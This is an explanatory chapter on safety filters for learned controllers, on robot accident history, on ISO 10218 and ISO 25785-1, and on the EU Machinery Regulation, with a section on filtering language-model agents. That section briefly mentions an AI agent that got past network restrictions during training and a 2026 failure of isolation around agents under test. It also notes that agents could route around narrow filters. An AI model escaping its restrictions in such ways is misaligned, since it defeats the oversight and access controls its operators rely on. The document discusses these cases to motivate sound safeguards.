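*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss of performance from filtering is avoidable in principle. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which never lets the machine leave the largest possible safe set and never changes an action that would keep it there. If a controller trains and runs with this filter, and its score is within some margin of the best achievable behind the filter, then its score is also within that margin of the best that any completely safe controller could get.

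A perfect filter passes every safe controller's actions unchanged, so the best safe controller is still available behind the filter. The filter outputs only safe actions, so no filtered controller can do better than that one. Oh and colleagues also proved that a training method that normally converges to an optimal policy still does so with the filter in place.

Apart from some technical requirements, the theorem has these conditions:

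- Training always starts inside the safe set.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the way the world responds to actions changes over time.
- A perfect filter exists, and it does not change over time either.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A filter that assumes the warehouse robot's brakes are half as strong as they are would start braking at 0.90 metres instead of 0.525. The robot would be just as safe but slower, and the theorem would no longer guarantee its performance. The theorem also covers only the eventual result of training, not how long training takes.

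Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to either reach a goal without hitting pillars or circle as fast as possible inside a wall. Calculating the largest safe set exactly becomes impractical above about six continuous state variables. Their simulator supplied more than forty measurements, so they trained neural networks to approximate the safe set and the backup controller. One filter relied on the network's estimate of whether an action was safe. The other simulated the action followed by the backup controller's response, and allowed the action only if the car would reach a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

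The filter that simulated a stop recorded no violations in five training runs on each task. The filter that relied on the network's estimate recorded some, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter, one of which was the 2017 algorithm for limiting average cost. With either filter, the car ended training performing at least as well as with the unfiltered methods. Both filters used a learned backup, so the difference came from checking that the backup would stop the car. All the experiments were in simulation, and they did not test what happens when a filter's predictions are wrong.

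### Training with a filter, then flying with it

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared controllers for flying a small four-rotor drone, the Crazyflie 2.0, along a figure-eight path. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave it. They changed training in three ways. The filter corrected unsafe commands, the controller lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction, and every run started from a state the filter could certify as safe.

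In simulation, 0.22 per cent of training steps broke a limit with all three changes, against 82.8 per cent under standard training. Penalising violations without a filter reduced the figure to 67 per cent at best. The optimisation made each training step take five times as long, but controllers trained with filtered commands and safe starts reached 80 per cent of their final score ten times faster than the standard ones. With the filter running in the final test, the new training raised the score by up to 7.3 per cent over standard training without penalties and by 2 per cent over the best penalised version. It also cut the jerkiness of the commands by up to 75 per cent.

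In the final simulated tests, no controller broke a limit while the filter was on, but every controller did when the researchers switched it off, including those that had trained with it. Training with the filter had taught controllers to work well with it but not to operate safely without it. A developer therefore cannot use a clean record with the filter on as evidence about the controller alone, just as Waymo's record is evidence about the whole car.

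The researchers then flew each controller five times on a real Crazyflie, with the filter planning 0.4 seconds ahead. Training with the filter improved the score by up to 20 per cent over the standard controller. Compared with a controller trained with a penalty for violations, it improved the score by at most 1.5 per cent and made the commands 7 per cent jerkier.

The flights also show how a hard constraint can weaken in practice. The filter's proof requires an upper limit on the error of its model. The largest measured error was 0.1267, but the researchers treated the many unusually large errors as outliers and set the limit at 0.0515, the average plus three standard deviations. The filter was therefore designed for errors only about 40 per cent as large as the largest one measured. If one step in 1,000 exceeded the limit, a flight of 375 steps would have about a 31 per cent chance of including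 at least one step that the proof did not cover.

They also softened the limits on the drone's position, speed and tilt, letting the filter exceed them with a penalty, because it could not always find a plan within them. They report that the real flights could not succeed without this change. A small excess error need not cause a violation, and the flights are evidence that a filter can improve a real machine's behaviour. But they do not show that the constraints hold on every run.

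### Putting the limit inside the network

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) builds a limit into the controller instead of checking commands during use. A quantity y in the machine's state must stay below this limit. The method marks out a buffer zone just inside the limit and forces the network to follow a single straight-line formula throughout it. A ReLU network already consists of many straight pieces, and the method makes one piece cover the whole buffer.

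If both the controller and the machine followed straight-line formulas there, the rate at which y changes would be highest at a corner of the buffer, so checking the corners would cover every point inside. Real machines only approximately follow such formulas. If ε is the largest error of the approximation, the condition at each corner is

dy/dt ≤ −2ε

One ε allows for the error at the corner and the other for the error at points in between. When the condition holds at every corner, y cannot rise anywhere in the buffer, so the machine cannot cross it. The buffer must also be too wide for the machine to jump over in one step. For a robot that moves at up to 1.5 metres a second and receives ten commands a second, the buffer must be at least 0.15 metres wide.

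Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole. The system's state has four variables, so the box-shaped buffer has 16 corners. The limit was that a pole already leaning by a certain amount must not lean further. By episode 1,180, the controller met the condition throughout the buffer and earned the maximum reward. An ordinary controller trained with the same procedure and penalties also reached the maximum reward but never met the condition throughout the buffer.

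The guarantee holds only after training succeeds, so violations can still occur during training. It also assumes that the system is deterministic. Engineers estimate ε from samples, and the proof fails if their estimate is too low. Each retrained version needs a new check, which takes little work for a box with 16 corners, but a box with 40 state variables would have about a trillion corners.

The command must also directly affect how fast y changes. A robot's distance from a wall meets this condition if the command sets the robot's speed. If the command sets only its acceleration, the robot carries on moving towards the wall for a while whatever the controller does. Engineers call these limits of relative degree 1 and 2, respectively. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the method to higher degrees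 by using the buffer to absorb the machine's momentum. It demonstrates this in simulations of a pendulum and a space shuttle landing, again for systems without randomness.

### Filters that learn how the world behaves

Most of these methods need a model of how the machine moves. Goodall and Belardinelli studied filters that estimate this model from experience. Their system trains a task controller to earn reward and a backup controller only to avoid violations. At each step t, the filter estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the machine takes the proposed action and the backup controller then takes over. It permits the action only if this probability is below a small budget ε_t.

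The budgets for all the steps add up to at most ε, the risk that the designer accepts for the whole run. For a 1 per cent risk over 100 steps, each step could have a budget of 0.01 per cent. If the estimated probabilities are correct, the probability of a violation during the run is at most ε, whatever the task controller proposes. This is a claim of the middle strength, but it covers whole runs and still holds after the task controller is retrained.

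The estimates are the weak point. To guarantee a model learned from experience, the proof requires the system to have tried every action in every state a number of times that grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² · |S|

where H is how many steps ahead the filter has to look, ε′ is the permitted error and |S| is the number of states. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.001 and 100 states, this comes to 10 billion, before a further logarithmic factor. The requirement covers dangerous actions as well as safe ones, so engineers could hardly gather such data on a real machine.

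In tests on small simulated worlds, the method did much better than this figure suggests, reaching the required safety probability in almost every case. Most of the failures were in the larger worlds. For problems such as video games, the researchers replaced the table of states with a neural network that predicts what happens next, so the guarantee depends on that network being accurate enough.

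### Errors that defeat a filter

The robot and the wall show how much depends on each assumption. Suppose the filter starts braking at exactly 0.525 metres, and one thing differs from what the engineer assumed:

| What is different | Speed when the robot hits the wall |
|---|---|
| The floor is wet, so the brakes are half as strong | 1.06 metres a second |
| The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond | 0.95 metres a second |
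| The scanner overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres | 0.77 metres a second |
| The wall is glass and the scanner does not detect it | 1.5 metres a second |

An engineer can add a margin for the first three. A filter that allowed for all three would have to start braking at 1.15 metres, more than twice the original distance, and the robot would drive slowly more of the time. No margin helps with the glass wall, because the filter doesn't detect it and so doesn't brake. If the filter and the learned controller use the same scanner, both get the same wrong reading.

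The proof also does not cover events that the model rules out. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to build a shield, any such event counts as a win for the controller. This is sensible, since no shield can prepare for everything, but it means that the shield may permit any action after such an event.

The definition of what is unsafe can be incomplete too. A filter that only prevents collisions would let the robot park in front of a fire exit. A backup action that is normally safe can also cause harm, as when a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. The robot also needs to keep farther from moving hazards, such as people walking towards it, than from a wall.

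An engineer can list and measure most of these weaknesses, unlike those of a learned controller. A technician can test braking strength, delay and scanner error every month. The filter can also record every command it blocks, which gives the developer a count of near misses that SeaWorld never had.

### Filters for language-model agents

Some rules for language-model agents are easy to filter. On the request tasks in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, a counter that refused any request above the written limit would have stopped the agents from exceeding it, whatever their training had taught them. The rule that a changed product needs a new report and a new approval before publication could also become a shield, because it concerns the order of a few recorded events:

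G(publish → (new report ∧ new approval))

Such filters work when the software can observe every event that matters. Most of what people want from these agents is harder to express. The robot's safe set is a region defined by distance and speed, but no measurement shows how close an email is to being deceptive. The same command to delete a folder may be routine or may destroy a company's only copy of its accounts, depending on facts outside the command. An engineer would have to write down the difference before a filter could enforce it.

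Filters also need to predict consequences. A filter can use the robot's stopping distance to calculate when it will be too late to act, but no equation predicts what a supplier will do with a confidential document. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that an unsafe action becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps, as when a car that is too close to brake hits something soon afterwards. Software that an agent installs today could cause damage months later, so a filter that looks a fixed number of steps ahead could miss it.

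An agent that writes and runs programs can also reach the same result in many ways. A filter that blocks only the email tool does not stop the agent from writing a program that sends the message by another route. The agent that got past OpenAI's network restrictions during training is an example.

Choosing a backup action is also less straightforward for a software agent than for a vehicle. Pausing to ask a person is roughly equivalent to braking and is often safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may leave staff without access to either copy.

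Developers can use another language model to judge each proposed action, so they don't have to write every rule in advance. But this filter is also a learned system. In the simulated car experiments of Oh and colleagues, the filter that relied on a network's estimate reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The successful attacks on Go programs suggest that someone who searches for a learned filter's mistakes may find them. A developer could measure how often the filter fails and claim a bound on the probability of failure, but could not claim that the filter enforces a hard constraint.

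Limiting what an agent can access is easier than judging what it intends to do. An agent that does not have the password to the payment system, and cannot obtain it, cannot make a payment however it words the request.

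## Keeping people and machines apart

Factories limited what machines could reach, mostly with fences, long before anyone had to restrict a software agent's passwords. Most of the robots behind those fences repeat a written program and have no learned controller, so engineers can predict their movements far more exactly than the warehouse robot's. They still need a fence, because a heavy arm will hit anyone in its path even when it follows its program perfectly.

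### The death of Robert Williams

In January 1979 Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant kept its castings in a five-storey rack system made by Litton Industries, where one-ton carts with mechanical arms shelved and retrieved parts. Judge Sullivan wrote for the Michigan Court of Appeals that Williams entered the third level to investigate a malfunction. Press accounts say he went in to fetch parts by hand, because the inventory readings were wrong or because the robot was too slow. A cart hit him from behind and killed him. The system kept running, and colleagues found his body half an hour later.

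Williams's family sued Litton. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, they claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded them $10 million in 1983, and Litton later settled without admitting negligence. Litton then tried to recover its costs from Ford, arguing that Ford had not sent Williams on Litton's training course and had let him into the racks without locking off the power. The Michigan courts rejected this claim because Litton had already settled. If both complaints were right, the robot lacked a physical safeguard and nobody followed the procedure of locking off its power.

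### The US fatality record

For the NIOSH study *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". He found 41 deaths in 26 years and read the short description of each.

| What the description mentions | Deaths, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| A stationary robot | 34 |
| Contact with a robot moving under its own power | 32 |
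| Maintenance at the time of the accident | 24 |
| A robot cell, cage or curtain | 10 |

These are minimum figures, because Layne could count only what the descriptions included. The descriptions mention maintenance in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, but the increase may only mean that the descriptions became fuller. His data also do not show how many of the 24 maintenance deaths happened with a guard open, which is the number that would be most useful for judging fences.

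The available details suggest that people died because they entered a robot's space while it had power. In 12 of the 17 maintenance deaths where the description names the task, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne also summarises four investigations. One worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power. Another died when an accidentally tripped light sensor set a robotic platform moving. A third was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when the moulding machine began its next cycle. The fourth was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted. Layne concludes that the best protection against traditional robots is to keep people out of the guarded area, and to shut down the power completely and lock it off during any non-routine work.

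The number of deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot therefore probably fell, but the deaths are American and the installations are global, and Layne thinks his search missed some deaths. It is also impossible to tell from the data how much of any fall was due to fences rather than better machines or better training.

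Mobile and stationary robots tend to cause different severe injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in reports to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. A fence can enclose a stationary robot, but a robot that shares aisles with staff needs a barrier that moves with it.

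### ISO 10218 and the distance to keep

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the fence, the gate and the work the robot does. ISO (2025) published the current version of Part 2 in February 2025. According to Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), Part 2 covers design, operation, maintenance and disposal. ANSI, the US standards institute, reports that Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223 and Part 1 from 50 to 95, and that the United States has adopted both as national standards.

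Some of the extra length comes from safety functions, the specific things a robot's controls must do to protect people, such as stopping when a gate opens. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 version required only a few of these and the new Part 1 requires more than 20. The Robot Report adds that Part 1 now includes cybersecurity requirements. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains that very weak robots, which can do little harm, now form their own class with reduced requirements for their controls, while the great majority of robots remain under the usual stricter ones.

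The standard also allows people and robots to work together without a fence under certain conditions. IBF Solutions names three forms of collaboration. In the first, a person guides the robot by hand. In the second, the robot's power and force are low enough that contact does not injure anyone. In the third, called speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before they get too close. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the ISO working group discourages the word "cobot", short for collaborative robot, because any robot can work in a collaborative application if it has the right external equipment.

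The separation must cover the distance that both the person and the robot travel before the robot has stopped:

S = v_p·(t + v/b) + v·t + v²/(2b) + C

Here v_p is the person's speed, v the robot's speed, t the time the system takes to react, b the braking rate and C a margin for errors. The warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second every second, so it takes 0.6 seconds to stop. In that time the robot covers 0.525 metres, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.96 metres. The separation therefore has to be about 1.49 metres plus the margin C, nearly three times the distance the robot needs to stop short of a wall.

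The margin allows for sensor errors and for parts of the body that the sensors do not detect. If the scanner can be wrong by 10 centimetres, and a person's hand can be 40 centimetres in front of the legs it detects, the distance rises to nearly 2 metres. If the person runs at 3 metres a second, the distance is about 2.3 metres without any margin.

Slowing the robot shortens the distance considerably:

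| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Separation before margins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres a second | 0.77 seconds | 2.09 metres |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

A robot can keep working near people if it slows as they approach. The monitor that slows it works like a safety filter that brakes before a wall, except that people can move.

The formula does not depend on the learned controller's goals. Retraining the controller leaves the required separation unchanged, but worn brakes or a heavier load change it, and an engineer can measure both. The guarantee holds only if the sensor detects the person, the person moves no faster than the formula assumes, and the robot is safe once it has stopped.

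### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged humanoid robot may not be safe even after its power is cut. Cutting the power is the last resort for most machines because it works whatever the software does. A wheeled robot stands still without power, but a two-legged one has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. Some humanoids now weigh close to 90 kilograms. "It can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva, of the safety-engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told the Wall Street Journal in a 2026 report carried by Mint.

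The fall also changes the separation calculation. A robot 1.7 metres tall that falls without bending can hit someone 1.7 metres from its feet, or further if its arms are out, so the 1.49 metres that protects people from a wheeled robot may not be enough. If the robot instead has to lower itself to the ground before the power goes off, its balance software has to work during the emergency. That software may be a learned controller, and may be the part that has just failed.

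ISO is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, described it to ZDNet Korea (2026). The experts working on it could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so it will cover "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots. These are robots that can fall when they lose power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ISO approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they aim to publish the standard in about May 2028.

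Some humanoids already work in factories, but not beside people. Mint reports that robots made by Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory.

### The case for leaving the cage

Humanoid makers have several arguments for letting their robots work without a cage, and the best of them do not depend on trained behaviour. Brad Porter, the chief executive of Cobot, told the Wall Street Journal that his wheeled robots move at walking speed and do not have a crushing grip, so they put little energy into the space around them. Dexmate, a California company, puts the battery and electronics in its robots' wheeled base to keep the centre of mass low, and its co-founder said the robot will not fall. Both are inherently safe designs, which machine-safety standards rank above guards, and an engineer can check them with a scale and a force gauge.

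Neura Robotics, a German company, has kept legs on its robot. Its founder said that if something fails, such as a knee joint, the 80-kilogram robot tries to recover its balance, and that if it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This would shrink the danger area, but someone has to test it with a person-sized dummy beside the robot, for each joint that could fail and with the power off.

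Other makers rely on better sensing. Nvidia sells a safety system that interprets sensor data, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue when they are safe. Amit Goel, who runs the company's robotics partnerships, said that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". This design allows finer judgements than a fixed distance, but it makes the safeguard less independent and so harder to verify, because an error in one part can reach the other.

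Noble Machines, which is building a humanoid for mines and construction sites, argues that the greatest safety benefit comes from sending robots to dangerous places instead of people. That is a good argument for replacing people near toxic chemicals, but it is not relevant to whether a robot should be allowed to work beside the people who remain.

Makers also say they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. However, these robots have only begun to enter workplaces, and some work in enclosures. To interpret this record, one would need to know how many hours people have spent within reach of a humanoid. Some minor incidents have occurred. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China.

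Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, which would be by about April 2028, shortly before ISO plans to publish its standard. He notes that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot does in ideal conditions. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies training data, told him that homes combine children, pets, clutter and changing light, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in collecting and learning from failures. Cass recommends a continuous cycle of learning from failures. iMerit would profit from this, but Waymo's experience with school buses suggests that even a company with such a cycle can keep finding faults after release.

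*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of which deal with physical safety issues such as collision avoidance and falls. Fewer deal with standards, which lag behind the technology.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will soon set rules for some of these machines, replacing a directive from 2006. According to the consolidated text of 29 May 2026, it applies from 20 January 2027, and the duty on member states to lay down penalties begins on 20 October 2026. The Regulation does not cover cars, aircraft, weapons or machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, so it would apply to the warehouse robot but not to a Waymo taxi.

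It has a special set of requirements for machines "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must meet three conditions:

- They must not cause the machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- Where software performs a safety function, they must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and someone must keep the data for a year.
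- People must be able to correct the machine at all times, to keep it inherently safe.

Manufacturers must also assess in advance the hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way they intend. They must prevent any change to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning.

The first condition is worded as a hard constraint, with no permitted average or probability. Training alone cannot show that a machine meets this condition, but a fence, a limit on the motors or a verified boundary in the software could. The Regulation's general principles soften the condition by accepting that current technology may not meet every objective, in which case the manufacturer must come as close as possible. The condition also restricts a machine only as far as the manufacturer's definition does. A definition such as "carries bins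 in aisles 1 to 12" sets a real limit, but "helps around the house" allows almost anything.

The European Union includes machine-learning systems that perform safety functions in the first part of its list of categories with a serious inherent risk, and their manufacturers must follow specific procedures to show conformity. The entry covers only systems that perform the safety function, so it does not apply when a learned controller drives the robot but a simple scanner and relay stop it. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the part that protects people simple.

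However, the text does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, says that this has caused considerable debate and that the term covers more than many technologists might assume. The definition matters most for a controller that learned before its sale and does not change afterwards, because on a narrow reading it no longer evolves and the special conditions would not apply to it. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) treats self-evolving systems and robot autonomy as central new features of the law, so how much of the reform applies to the robots now on sale will depend on what the term means.

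The Regulation requires that a loss of power not lead to a hazardous situation and that a machine be stable enough not to overturn or fall. A two-legged robot that drops when its battery fails would have trouble meeting either requirement near people. For about sixteen months, from January 2027 to the planned publication of ISO 25785-1, humanoid makers will have to meet these requirements without a dedicated international standard for such machines.

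### Access, shutdown and permissions

Every guard has to open at some point, and while it is open a procedure has to protect the person inside. In the basic procedure, lockout, a technician switches off the power, padlocks the switch and keeps the key, so that nobody can restart the machine by mistake. Lockout depends on someone following it, so it ranks below a fence in the hierarchy of controls, but the padlock makes it much stronger than an instruction alone.

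Some work needs the power on, such as teaching a robot a new movement. For this, ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a mode selector that locks in each position, such as a switch with a removable key, or access codes that restrict certain functions. Where a machine has to run with a guard open, the European Union requires the selector to disable every other mode, permit dangerous movements only while someone holds a control, allow them only under reduced risk, and prevent anyone from starting them by triggering a sensor. The last condition addresses accidents like the one with the light sensor. If the selector cannot meet all four conditions at once, it must activate other protection for the area.

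Somebody also needs the authority to stop the machine. Under the Regulation, an emergency stop must work in every mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. But such devices are "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", since a person has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers the last half metre to the robot in about 0.3 seconds, even if the robot isn't moving. Workers need to know how to stop the machine and that nobody will punish them for doing so. At SeaWorld, a manager criticised trainers who ended a show early because a whale was behaving dangerously.

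A software agent has no body to fence off, so the limits have to be on its accounts, passwords and network connections. A company can let an agent read invoices but not pay them, require a person's approval before it deletes anything, and keep the controls for revoking its access on systems the agent cannot change. Isolation around AI agents under test also failed in 2026.

### Lost usefulness, bypassed guards and bad construction

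A fence prevents accidents partly by ruling out some work, such as lifting a patient. For industrial robots, the added cost is often modest because the robots themselves are so expensive, as Posch (2026) notes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*. Speed and separation monitoring slows the work instead. If the warehouse robot has to slow from 1.5 to 0.5 metres a second for a tenth of its route, the journey takes 20 per cent longer. Some businesses lose less from separation than they expect, as SeaWorld did when it kept its shows running with trainers at a distance. Where the job requires contact, the realistic option is to limit the robot's force, weight and speed, and accept lower productivity.

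People also get past barriers. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over a safety fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. Posch writes that Urada set off the robot by accident, and that his colleagues could not help him because they did not know how to turn it off. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier and apparently thought the area behind the robot was safe.

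Both men went in to do a job, and designers can remove many of the reasons for going in. If scrap falls down a chute to the outside, nobody has to go in for it. The European Union requires guards that are hard to bypass and that, where the design allows, let essential maintenance be done without removing them. People will still climb some fences, but a fence fails only when someone crosses it, whereas a learned controller can fail when everyone is in the right place, just as the orca Tilikum killed Dawn Brancheau although she had followed every protocol.

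A barrier can also be badly built. Suppose a gate cuts a robot arm's power when it opens, the arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop, and it can reach to within half a metre of the gate. Someone walking in at 1.6 metres a second is within its reach after 0.31 seconds, while the arm is still moving. This may be worse than an obvious gap, because people trust the gate. The designer has to move the gate back about another half a metre or fit a lock that holds it shut until the arm has stopped. For guards of this type, the Regulation also requires that a missing or broken part stops the machine or keeps it from starting.

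A barrier that uses a neural network to recognise people is harder to check than a gate switch, because it has the uncertainties of a learned system. A gate switch has very few states, and an engineer can build a rig that opens the gate 3,000 times over a weekend without anyone standing in front of the robot. If the robot stops every time, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that the chance of a failure is below one in 1,000 openings, for a switch in the same condition.
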